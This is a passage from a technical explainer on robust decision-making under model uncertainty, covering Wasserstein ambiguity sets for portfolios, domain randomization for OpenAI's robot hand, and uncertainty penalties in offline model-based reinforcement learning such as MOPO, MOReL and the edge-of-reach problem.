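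The radius that performs best can be too small for the certificate to be dependable. An investor who cares more about the certificate can use the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the record with replacement. Each new dataset leaves out about a third of the observations, which the investor uses to estimate the true cost. The investor then chooses the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds that estimate in, say, 90% of the new datasets. In the experiment, this method's reliability was noticeably above the target, possibly because the resampled datasets overlap.

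All of these data-driven radii shrank roughly as $N^{-1/2}$. They fell about tenfold between 30 and 3,000 observations, whereas the formula gives a 37% reduction.

### Why a smaller set can be enough

The Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and the truth equals the largest gap between a function's average on the record and its true average, over all functions with a slope of at most 1. A ball that covers the truth therefore protects every such cost function at the same time, including those that depend on fine details of all ten returns together. The investor needs protection only for the cost function of the chosen portfolio.

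In the portfolio problem, the certificate holds whenever the radius times the slope is at least the amount by which the record understates the portfolio's true cost. For a portfolio chosen in advance, this error shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ however many assets there are. Searching for the best portfolio makes the error larger, but the investor is still choosing only ten weights, not an arbitrary function of ten variables.

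Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that the smallest radius that makes the certificate reliable is never larger than the smallest radius at which the ball contains the true distribution, and it may be much smaller. However, the smaller radius applies to a single problem, so it needs recalibrating if the investor changes the cost function or the list of permitted portfolios. A ball that contains the true distribution remains valid after such changes.

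In Guo's simulations of 4,000 portfolio problems, each with five assets and 25 observations, a ball around the empirical distribution with a bootstrapped radius never contained the true distribution, yet the certificate was valid every time. Guo could only approximate the distances, so the coverage figures for portfolios are rough, but the gap between 0% coverage and 100% validity is too large for this to matter much.

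### Learning the center and the radius

A ball can be centered on a predicted distribution instead of the empirical one. Guo proposes using one model to predict this center and a second to predict the radius from features such as the sample size and the volatility. If the first model is good, the true distribution is closer to the center and a smaller ball will cover it.

Because the second model can be wrong, Guo corrects it by conformal calibration, which turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. For each of $T$ practice problems whose true distributions are known, Guo computes the shortfall, the distance from the ball's center to the true distribution minus the predicted radius. Guo then ranks the shortfalls from smallest to largest and adds the one in position $(T+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up, to the next predicted radius. If the new problem is exchangeable with the practice problems,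 meaning that every ordering of the problems is equally likely, its shortfall is equally likely to take any rank. The adjusted ball then contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$.

The table gives results for a 95% target. Regret is how much more the chosen decision costs, on average, than the best decision under the true distribution.

| Center and radius | Newsvendor: truth in the ball | Newsvendor: regret | Portfolio: truth in the ball | Portfolio: average radius |
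|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution, bootstrapped radius | 91.1% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Learned center, learned radius | 95.6% | 1.22 | 80.9% | 0.130 |
| Learned center, learned radius with conformal margin | 95.5% | 1.22 | 95.3% | 0.138 |
| Learned center, fixed radius | 99.1% | 1.22 | 100% | 1.119 |

Calibration raised coverage in the portfolio problems from 81% to 95%, as intended, but did not improve the decisions. All four methods had an average regret of about 0.0033, and the regrets of the three with a learned center matched to eight decimal places. The methods were probably all choosing equal weights because the radii were so large. In the newsvendor problems, the radius cannot affect the order quantity, so regret depends only on the center, and the learned center did worse than the plain record.

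Guo acknowledges the method's limits. The true distance is unobservable in an ordinary application, so the method requires simulated problems, repeated environments or a substitute measure with a known error. The 95% coverage is an average over problems, and in the newsvendor tests it ranged from 84% to 98% depending on the type of demand and the sample size. A target of 95% also requires at least 19 practice problems, because with fewer the rule gives an infinite radius. A test on real market data had only 12, so Guo had to use other margins.

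That test rebalanced a portfolio of 49 American industries every month from December 2007 to December 2025. The method with the largest safety margin had an annual volatility of 20.8% and a worst fall of 55%, almost the same as equal weights. The less cautious bootstrapped radius had an annual volatility of 16.9% and a worst fall of 48%. More caution about the distribution therefore increased both volatility and the worst fall, because the fallback was equal weights and not cash. The methods' estimated returns were too uncertain to rank them.

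### When the decision changes the distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the distribution of returns is the same whatever the investor buys. This is reasonable for a small investor, but a large one moves prices. Suppose a fund's purchases lower an asset's average return by 1 percentage point, and its data come from before it started buying. If the calibrated radius is 4 points with 30 observations, the ball may well be large enough to contain the shifted distribution. With 3,000 observations the radius is about 0.4 points, and the true distribution is almost certainly outside the ball. More data from before the purchases makes the guarantee worse, because the radius shrinks toward zero while the shift stays at 1 point.

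Planners are often in the fund's position, since actions unlike the recorded ones take them to situations the record does not cover. Cross-validation and bootstrapping cannot detect this because they measure how much results vary between parts of the record, and no part contains the new situations.

Coverage fell far below its target in some of Guo's tests. A neural network predicted the distribution of returns from current conditions, and Guo calibrated the radius for 95% coverage. Coverage was 94.7% for conditions within the range of the training data. Outside that range it was 91.0% on one side and 76.2% on the other, and it dropped to 19.4% when Guo deliberately gave the model the wrong form. In a separate sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change partway through, a fixed calibration covered the truth only 59% of the time. A rule that widened the radius after each miss covered it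 95% of the time, but needed 123 observations after the change to recover. An investor can perhaps tolerate those misses, but a planner cannot if a single miss means a crash.

The radius can also depend on the decision. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a class of problems that includes minimizing the variance of a portfolio. With a fixed radius $\theta$, the worst case adds $\theta$ times the sum of the squared weights to the estimated objective, which again favors spreading the money. If the radius is a function $\theta(x)$ of the portfolio $x$, the penalty becomes $\theta(x)$ times the same sum, and a decision far from past experience can carry a larger penalty. But the user has to specify that function as part of the problem.

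Robust Markov decision processes can do something similar over many steps, with a separate set for each state and action whose radius depends on the number of records for that pair. For an action that nobody has tried, that number is zero and the formula above gives no finite radius. Any limit on the radius has to come from outside the data, for example from physical laws or an engineer's judgment about how different the new situation could be.

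## A robot hand trained across randomized simulators

In robotics, the world model is usually a simulator, a program that uses the laws of mechanics and constants such as mass and friction to compute how bodies move. Engineers measure or guess those constants. In domain randomization, they train one policy in many versions of the simulator with different constants, so that the policy doesn't depend on any one guess.

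OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) and to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, places both systems at the start of a line of work that later expanded to include faster training on graphics processors and objects of unfamiliar shapes.

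### What a policy learns from a faulty simulator

The Doom controller's vanishing fireballs came from a learned model, but hand-written simulators contain impossible physics too. MuJoCo, the simulator OpenAI used, lets solid bodies overlap slightly when pressed together. A policy could learn a grip that works only because a fingertip sinks into the block.

A policy can also fail by overfitting to one set of simulator constants, even if it exploits no bug. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9. Each policy made the robot fall over when the mass differed even slightly from its training value.

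OpenAI saw the same weakness in the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. When trained on simulated images without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. Training on randomized images changed the errors to 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

### Randomizing the simulator

In the 2018 task, a five-fingered hand held a block in its palm and had to turn it to a target orientation. After each success it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 successes.

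Andrychowicz and colleagues first calibrated the simulator by recording the real fingers moving and adjusting 264 parameters until the simulated fingers moved in nearly the same way. At the start of each training episode, they drew new values for the simulator's constants at random and held them fixed until the episode ended. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy, which had no access to these values, to earn more reward across all the episodes. The finished policy ran on the real hand with no further training.

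The computer multiplied surface friction by a number between 0.7 and 1.3, joint damping by 0.3 to 3, and the strength of the motors' response by 0.75 to 1.5. Andrychowicz and colleagues also added effects that MuJoCo lacked, such as slack in the tendons, small random pushes on the block, and a delay of 80 milliseconds in about half of the motors. For the camera images, they varied the robot's color, the number of lights (four to six), the image contrast (50% to 150%) and the camera position (by up to 1.5 millimeters either way).

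They chose these ranges by hand, which took months of adjustment. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues replaced the manual choice with automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulator with the calibrated constants. Half of the time, the algorithm sets one constant to one end of its current range and draws the others at random. After 240 such episodes for that end, it moves the end outward by a small step if the average number of successes is 20 or more, and inward if the average is 10 or less.

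| Quantity in the block task | Range chosen by hand, 2018 | Range reached automatically, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 times the calibrated value | about 0.84 to 1.16 times the average |
| Mass of the block | 0.5 to 1.5 times the calibrated value | about 0.3 to 2.3 times the average |
| Gravity | 9.8 m/s² with small random changes | 6 to 14 m/s² |

The algorithm tests only one extreme at a time, so a policy can pass with a very heavy block and with very weak gravity without facing unfavorable extremes of every constant at once.

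Wide randomization ranges slow learning. In 2018, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to match what it learned in 3 years without randomization. Starting with narrow ranges reduces the slowdown. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, training took longer with wider ranges. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) describes the same difficulty in training a controller for a vehicle's powertrain.

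### Results on the real hand

The 2018 policy achieved a median of 13 successes per trial over ten trials on the real hand, compared with 50 in simulation. The median was 0 without any randomization, and 2 when Andrychowicz and colleagues left out only the random physical constants or only the added effects.

For the Rubik's Cube, a standard solver computed the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. Akkaya and colleagues started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. A full scramble took 43 steps (26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube), and half a scramble took 22 steps, including 15 face rotations. Each policy had ten trials of up to 50 steps.

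| Training | Average steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras alone | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first four rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With ten trials, a 60% success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%.

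The two policies trained for two weeks are directly comparable, and the difference between them is small. The policies that did much better trained for months on more computers, during which OpenAI also improved the simulator and changed the network, so their gains can't be attributed to wider ranges alone. The block task offers better evidence. With equal training time, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, while the one with ranges chosen by hand averaged 2.7. In simulation, they averaged 40.5 and 42.5 respectively, so the simulated scores did not predict the difference on the real hand.

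### An average over simulators

Domain randomization looks like worst-case planning because it uses a set of world models, but it maximizes a different quantity. As *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) sets out, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\bigl[J(\pi_\theta,\xi)\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ is a set of simulator constants, $p$ is the distribution from which the computer draws them, and $J(\pi_\theta,\xi)$ is the value of the policy with parameters $\theta$ in that simulator. The maximin rule would take the minimum over $\xi$ instead of the average.

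Average performance across simulators can favor a policy that fails completely in rare ones. Suppose a policy that tosses the block achieves 50 successes in 95% of simulators but drops the block immediately in the other 5%, where the surfaces are slippery. Suppose also that a more careful policy achieves 40 successes in every simulator.

| What training maximizes | Tossing policy | Careful policy |
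|---|---|---|
| Average over all simulators | 47.5 | 40 |
| Average over the worst half | 45 | 40 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 25 | 40 |
| Worst simulator | 0 | 40 |

The 5% in this example comes from how the engineers set the ranges, and it may have little to do with the chance that the real hand is slippery. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. The maximin rule ignores these probabilities and depends only on the ranges.

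### Training on the worst simulators

Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed an objective between the average and the minimum reward across simulators. Their algorithm, EPOpt, runs the policy once in each of many randomly drawn simulators and updates it using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs with the lowest total reward. This approximately maximizes the average reward in the worst simulators, a version of the conditional value-at-risk that the investor in the portfolio experiments used. If $\varepsilon$ is 100%, EPOpt is ordinary domain randomization, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero it approaches the maximin rule. Since the policy runs only once per simulator, a low score can also come from bad luck in an easy simulator.

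Starting with a small $\varepsilon$ made learning unstable. A policy trained only on its worst runs learns what to avoid but has few examples of what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore began with $\varepsilon$ at 100% and lowered it later.

EPOpt trained a policy for the hopping robot with $\varepsilon$ at 10%, drawing the torso mass from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. The policy worked at nearly every mass tested, and it never did noticeably worse than a policy trained for that particular mass. Caution barely reduced performance here, probably because one way of hopping suits all the masses. The tests took place in simulation, so they are weak evidence about real robots.

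An alternative is to train an adversary to interfere with the robot as much as it can. RAMBO, an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, trains its world model to play a similar role. Akkaya and colleagues tried adversaries that altered the hand's movements and pushed the cube. To their surprise, neural networks with random weights, redrawn every episode, worked better than trained adversaries. They think this is because random networks produce more varied disturbances, even though trained adversaries are stronger opponents. They compared the two by how well the policies transferred to other simulators, not to the real hand.

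### When the policy transfers

Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators and the real robot behaves exactly like one of them. A policy's shortfall in a simulator is how far its value falls below the best possible value there. No shortfall is negative, so the shortfall on the real robot is at most $M$ times the average. With 100 simulators and an average shortfall of 0.5 successes, the real shortfall could be as high as 50, so this bound guarantees good results on the real robot only if the average shortfall is very small.

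Memory helps keep the sim-to-real gap small. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen et al., 2021), a theoretical study, models randomization as a latent Markov decision process, in which a hidden random draw selects one decision process from a set at the start of each episode. A policy with memory can work out which process it is in and adjust, instead of using one compromise for all of them.

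In 2018 tests on the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successes, compared with 3 to 3.5 for policies without memory. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds in simulation, its memory contained enough information to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In 10,000 simulated trials with the Rubik's Cube, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues changed the physical constants partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again.

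This ability to adapt is an advantage over the workshop owner's robust plan, which stays the same no matter how many patches hold. But the policy was also most likely to drop the cube in the first few flips, before it had adjusted. Dropping a cube does little harm, but a robot whose first mistake is fatal has no time to adapt.

The theory relies on assumptions that real robots may not meet. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, all existing bounds on the loss from transfer require, at a minimum, that the number of actions be finite, while most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. The argument above and Chen and colleagues' analysis also assume that the real robot belongs to the randomized family.

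A policy trained across randomized simulators can be unsafe in reality even when the simulators are arbitrarily close to it. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example with a limit on the expected cost of unsafe behavior. The most rewarding action stays within the limit in every simulator, so the policy always takes it. In reality, the action's cost is slightly higher and exceeds the limit. Training on the worst simulator would not help, because the action is within the limit there too.

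### How wide the ranges should be

Work from 2026 mostly finds that moderate randomization ranges do best. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three widths for a walking humanoid robot. The error in its forward speed was 0.345 meters per second with narrow ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ones and 0.265 with wide ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The paper attributes the larger error with very wide ranges to conservative behavior. *Physical AI* also warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures seen in deployment.

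Even modest randomization can reduce performance in familiar conditions. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor timing varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomized test episodes, the policy trained with this variation earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for one trained with fixed values. During training, however, the policy trained with variation earned less, 398 compared with 428.

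Which properties a simulator randomizes matters as much as how widely it varies them. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot arms controlled by networks that turn images and instructions into actions. Varying the camera position and table height raised real-world success more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, and varying everything worked best. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit on the real robot from randomizing the strength of the motors' response.

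*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important constants first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Offline domain randomization goes further and fits the distribution of constants to recorded data from the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) aims to justify this method theoretically. The fitted distribution reflects only the recorded conditions, as does the investor's calibrated radius.

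### Effects that no range covers

If the simulator has the wrong friction constant, randomizing over a wide enough range will include the right one, but an effect missing from the simulator has no constant to vary. In 2018, the real hand sometimes got stuck because the edge of an object caught in a screw hole, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The real hand also never got beyond a few rotations in a row with a sphere. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that the cause might be unmodeled imperfections such as the screw holes, or that they had not randomized the constants for rolling.

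Random pushes and random networks substitute for effects missing from the simulators. They train the policy to recover from disturbances in general, which helps if the real effect resembles one of those disturbances. A random push does not reproduce the effect of a screw hole that always catches in the same place.

Rajeswaran and colleagues report that EPOpt is robust to "unmodeled effects", by which they mean constants that were fixed in the training simulators but changed in the test simulators. The simulator already contained those constants, so the test measures robustness to wrong values, not to physics missing from the simulator.

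Adding missing physics to a simulator can work better than widening its randomization ranges. Akkaya and colleagues modeled how the tendons link neighboring finger joints and recalibrated their simulator. On a simplified cube, the average number of face rotations on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3.

Even then, the real system can change. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block policy on their updated hand, the policy averaged 4.0 successes, down from 18.8.

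## Penalizing actions on which an ensemble of learned models disagrees

OpenAI's engineers could vary friction and mass because their simulator contained both. A hospital often has no simulator of its patients, only a record of which treatments they received and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning learns from such a record alone, without new trials. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) name healthcare and industrial automation as suitable areas, since trying new actions there requires an expert's oversight.

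One approach is to train a neural network, the world model, on the record to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The computer then starts from a recorded state, simulates some steps with the current policy choosing the actions (a rollout), and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The Doom controller learned in much the same way, but its designers could have gone back to the game for more data. In the offline setting, no new data can correct the network's errors.

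Kidambi and colleagues tried to detect those places with an ensemble, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar method at the same time in *MOPO*. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same record from different random starting weights, usually with the data in a different order. The networks should learn roughly the same thing where the record is dense, but where it is empty, their predictions depend on accidents of training and should differ. The size of their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data.

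### Turning uncertainty into a penalty

MOPO subtracts a penalty from every simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the predicted reward is 5 and $u$ is 2, the penalized reward is 3 when $\lambda$ is 1 and −5 when $\lambda$ is 5. Any ordinary learning algorithm can maximize the penalized reward.

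MOReL draws a sharp line instead. It measures the largest difference between any two networks' predictions of the next state,

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\ \bigl\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\bigr\|$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of network $i$. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it pays a fixed fine at every step.

A soft penalty lets a policy cross an uncertain region and come back, which Yu and colleagues consider a potential advantage. MOReL's rule makes more sense if a single uncertain step could be irreversible. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version of HALT that ends the rollout and gives zero reward from then on, which deters a planner only if continuing would have earned more than zero.

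### The guarantee and its condition

The argument for MOPO starts with the gap between a policy's value in the learned model and its true value. Imagine following the policy in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real world afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the value only through the one step that the model now predicts in place of the world. Adding up these changes gives

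$$\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi) = \gamma\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,\hat P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

where $\hat V(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the learned model $\hat P$, $V(\pi)$ is its true value, and $G(s,a)$ is how much better the next state is on average according to the model than in reality.

Nobody can compute $G$, because it depends on the true world. But it cannot be larger than a constant $c$ times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. With $\lambda = \gamma c$, the penalty then covers the damage from the model's errors, and no policy's penalized value exceeds its true value. The policy $\hat\pi$ that MOPO finds satisfies

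$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

where $\epsilon(\pi)$ is the total discounted $u$ along the policy's rollouts in the model. The policy that produced the record stays where data are plentiful, so its $\epsilon$ should be small, and $\hat\pi$ should do at least nearly as well.

Planning with this penalty is worst-case planning without a search for the worst model. The proof's only assumption about the true world is that it lies within $u$ of the learned model, so the penalized value is a lower bound on the policy's value in every world model within that distance. These models form a rectangular ambiguity set.

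The shortcut saves computation but can be very crude. In the workshop, the distance between a patch that holds 95% of the time and one that holds 75% of the time is 0.2. Under robust planning, this lowers the value of patching by 18. MOPO's formula uses the largest difference in value that the rewards allow, rather than the actual values of a good and a broken machine. With monthly rewards between −90 and 28 and a discount factor of 0.9, that difference is 1,180, and the penalty is 0.9 × 1,180 × 0.2, or 212.

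MOReL's guarantee requires a similar condition. MOReL defines a state-action pair as "known" if the model's error there is provably below a limit. With enough data, the remaining loss compared with the best policy depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on this loss is 1.3 times the largest one-step reward if the best policy enters that region after 500 steps. If it enters after 50 steps, the bound is 121 times the largest one-step reward, which is more than any policy can earn.

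Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case, because data without the states that the best policy visits doesn't contain the necessary information. Their experimental results are consistent with this. MOReL's policy for a simulated four-legged robot scored 3,663 when it learned from a partly trained policy's data, but 1,001 when it learned from the same amount of data from an untrained policy.

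In practice, neither method meets the condition its guarantee requires. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their error estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and MOReL replaces a provable limit with a disagreement threshold that the user has to tune. The guarantees assume an ideal $u$, so the methods' safety depends on how well the practical estimate tracks the real error.

### What the two methods actually penalize

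Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a normal distribution, and MOPO's practical penalty uses $u$, the largest spread that any of the networks predicts. Later accounts such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) incorrectly describe this penalty as disagreement.

The distinction between predicted spread and disagreement matters when the environment is random. A network that has learned everything about a fair coin still predicts a wide spread, so MOPO would penalize the toss although there is nothing left to learn. Disagreement would be close to zero, because all the networks would have learned the same odds. The standard benchmark tasks are deterministic simulations, and Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that all prediction error in such tasks is epistemic. Predicted spread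 can therefore stand in for ignorance in these tasks, but it may not in a setting with real randomness, such as a hospital.

Yu and colleagues compared the two penalties. In one task, the data came from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, and the policy had to make it jump while running. MOPO averaged 4,017 with its own penalty, more than twice the 1,809 that the best recorded episode scored under the new reward. It averaged 3,577 with disagreement as the penalty. With no penalty, it averaged −981, and results varied enormously between runs. The two penalties did equally well on two standard running and walking tasks.

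MOPO had to depart from the recorded behavior to succeed at jumping, so it was not too cautious on that task. When the recorded data showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, however, MOPO could produce running at an angle of 30° or 45° but failed at 60° and 90°.

Kidambi and colleagues trained policies with and without MOReL's safeguard. Without it, the policies for three of four robots improved at first and then deteriorated after a few hundred rounds of training. With it, they improved steadily, and their value in the pessimistic model never went far above their real value. Kidambi and colleagues attributed the deterioration to exploitation of the learned model, but later work has made that explanation less certain.

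### Whether the penalty is large where the model is wrong

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested the link between penalty and error. They used D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots, which has several records for each robot, made by policies of different quality. In their transfer experiments, they trained an ensemble on one record and tested it on the same robot's other records, which contained behavior the ensemble had not seen.

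Their second experiment looked at the data a planner produces when it exploits a model. They trained policies inside the learned models with no penalty and selected those whose total reward the models overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from the simulated steps into the true simulator to see what would really have happened next.

The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true prediction error. The correlation is 1 if the penalty ranks all the steps correctly by error and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the error.

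| Penalty | Unseen records, two-legged robot | Unseen records, hopping robot | Exploited rollouts, two-legged robot | Exploited rollouts, hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest spread predicted by any network (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of all the networks' predictions pooled | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
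| Variation in the likelihood the networks assign to a next state | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties give information about the error, but the last two give little, even though other researchers had used them in published systems. A penalty computed from an ensemble is therefore not necessarily informative.

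For the two-legged robot, all three of the better penalties were less reliable on exploited rollouts than on unseen records. If penalty and error followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.8 would mean that, of two steps chosen at random, the one with the larger error has the larger penalty about 80% of the time. At 0.6, it would be about 71%. But a planner doesn't choose steps at random. The policies in this test were trained without a penalty, so their training didn't favor steps where the penalty was wrongly small. Training against the penalty does favor such steps, so the test probably overstates how reliable the penalties would be for a policy trained that way.

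Lu and colleagues also measured how well the penalties pick out the worst errors. When a step from the worst 1% was compared with another step, the pooled standard deviation was higher for the bad step 93% of the time. But because such steps are rare, the average precision was 0.25, which means that roughly three in four alarms were false. A threshold like MOReL's would therefore either miss some of the worst errors or block many steps that are fine.

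The penalties detected prediction errors better than they detected distance from the recorded data. Some steps far from the data had small errors and small penalties. This is useful when the model has learned something general about how the robot moves, and it probably explains how MOPO could learn to jump. But it also means a small penalty is not evidence that the data contain anything similar.

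The weight $\lambda$ acts as the radius, and the theory offers little help in choosing it. Lu and colleagues searched automatically for the best combination of penalty, weight, number of networks and rollout length for each of twelve tasks. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, and the best rollout lengths from 5 to 47 steps. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, the tuned method averaged 65, compared with 34 for MOPO's own settings. A single automatic rule for all tasks averaged 49.

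Tuning like this requires knowing how well each policy performs in the real environment. Benechehab and colleagues note that current offline methods are given a budget of real-environment tests. Someone who cannot run trials has no comparable way to set the radius, so the tuned scores probably overstate the performance to expect in a hospital.

### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every network makes. The example of the twenty poorly modeled actions showed how much shared errors reduce protection, and there are good reasons to expect such errors in a real ensemble.

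Suppose a warehouse robot's training data covers only a flat concrete floor, and just beyond it is a loading dock with a one-meter drop. All the networks have learned that a robot that rolls forward stays at the same height. Because they share an architecture and training method, they are likely to extend this pattern past the edge in the same way. Their predictions would be close together and all wrong by a meter.

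*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a variant of MOReL that starts from the set of all models in the hypothesis class whose error on the record is within a given margin of the lowest. A model with a drop at the edge of the dock fits the record as well as any other, so this set includes it if the hypothesis class does. The theory covers the worst case over the whole set, but the practical method checks only an ensemble, which is a handful of models from the set that all come from the same training procedure.

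More data doesn't remove every error that the models share. Benechehab and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from too little data, from approximation error, which comes from a mismatch between the kind of model and the world. The usual networks predict each component of the next state independently of the others. If the state represents a robot's joint angle by its sine and cosine, independent predictions can violate the fixed relationship between the two and describe an angle that doesn't exist. Every network in the ensemble makes this independence assumption, so comparing them won't expose it.

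A Bayesian neural network replaces an ensemble's few trained copies with a posterior, a probability distribution over all settings of the network's weights given the data. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers approximate it, often with a simpler distribution (variational Bayes). Lu and colleagues report that ensembles generally outperform these approximations. They are summarizing earlier work on uncertainty estimates, so this is weaker evidence about planning than a direct comparison of planners would be.

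Even an exact posterior would cover only the weights of one architecture. Depending on the prior, it might give some probability to a drop beyond the concrete floor, but it could not correct the sine and cosine problem. Gaussian processes, an older Bayesian method without neural networks, typically become more uncertain with distance from the data. How quickly they do so depends on an assumption about how smooth the world is, and they are harder to apply to large problems. RAMBO does not use an uncertainty estimate.

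### When a perfect model makes things worse

If penalties work by preventing exploitation of model errors, a better model should help, and a perfect one should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else.

A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the usual penalties are zero and the methods become identical. One set of runs can therefore represent them all. The table compares these runs with MOBILE, the best earlier method that uses a penalty, and with a fix called RAVL. The records come from a partly trained policy ("medium"), everything a policy did while learning up to that level ("mixed"), or both a partly trained and a fully trained policy ("medium-expert").

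| Robot and record | Learned model, MOBILE's penalty | True simulator, penalty zero | True simulator, RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Two-legged runner, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Two-legged runner, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopping robot, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopping robot, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopping robot, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
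| Two-legged walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Two-legged walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Two-legged walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Five of the nine scores fell by 84% to 95%, two fell by 22% and 31%, and two hardly changed. (The paper prints identical scores for those last two, along with a 7% drop that doesn't match them, so one of the figures may be a mistake.) Model error cannot have caused these failures, because there was none.

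The cause is the way these methods learn values. They train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each estimate is thus built on another one. To keep model errors from accumulating, the rollouts start from recorded states and stop after a few steps, often one or five.

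Some states can be reached only on the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. Such a state appears in the training data as a next state, $s'$, but never as a starting point, $s$. The algorithm therefore uses the state's estimated value to update other estimates but never updates that value.

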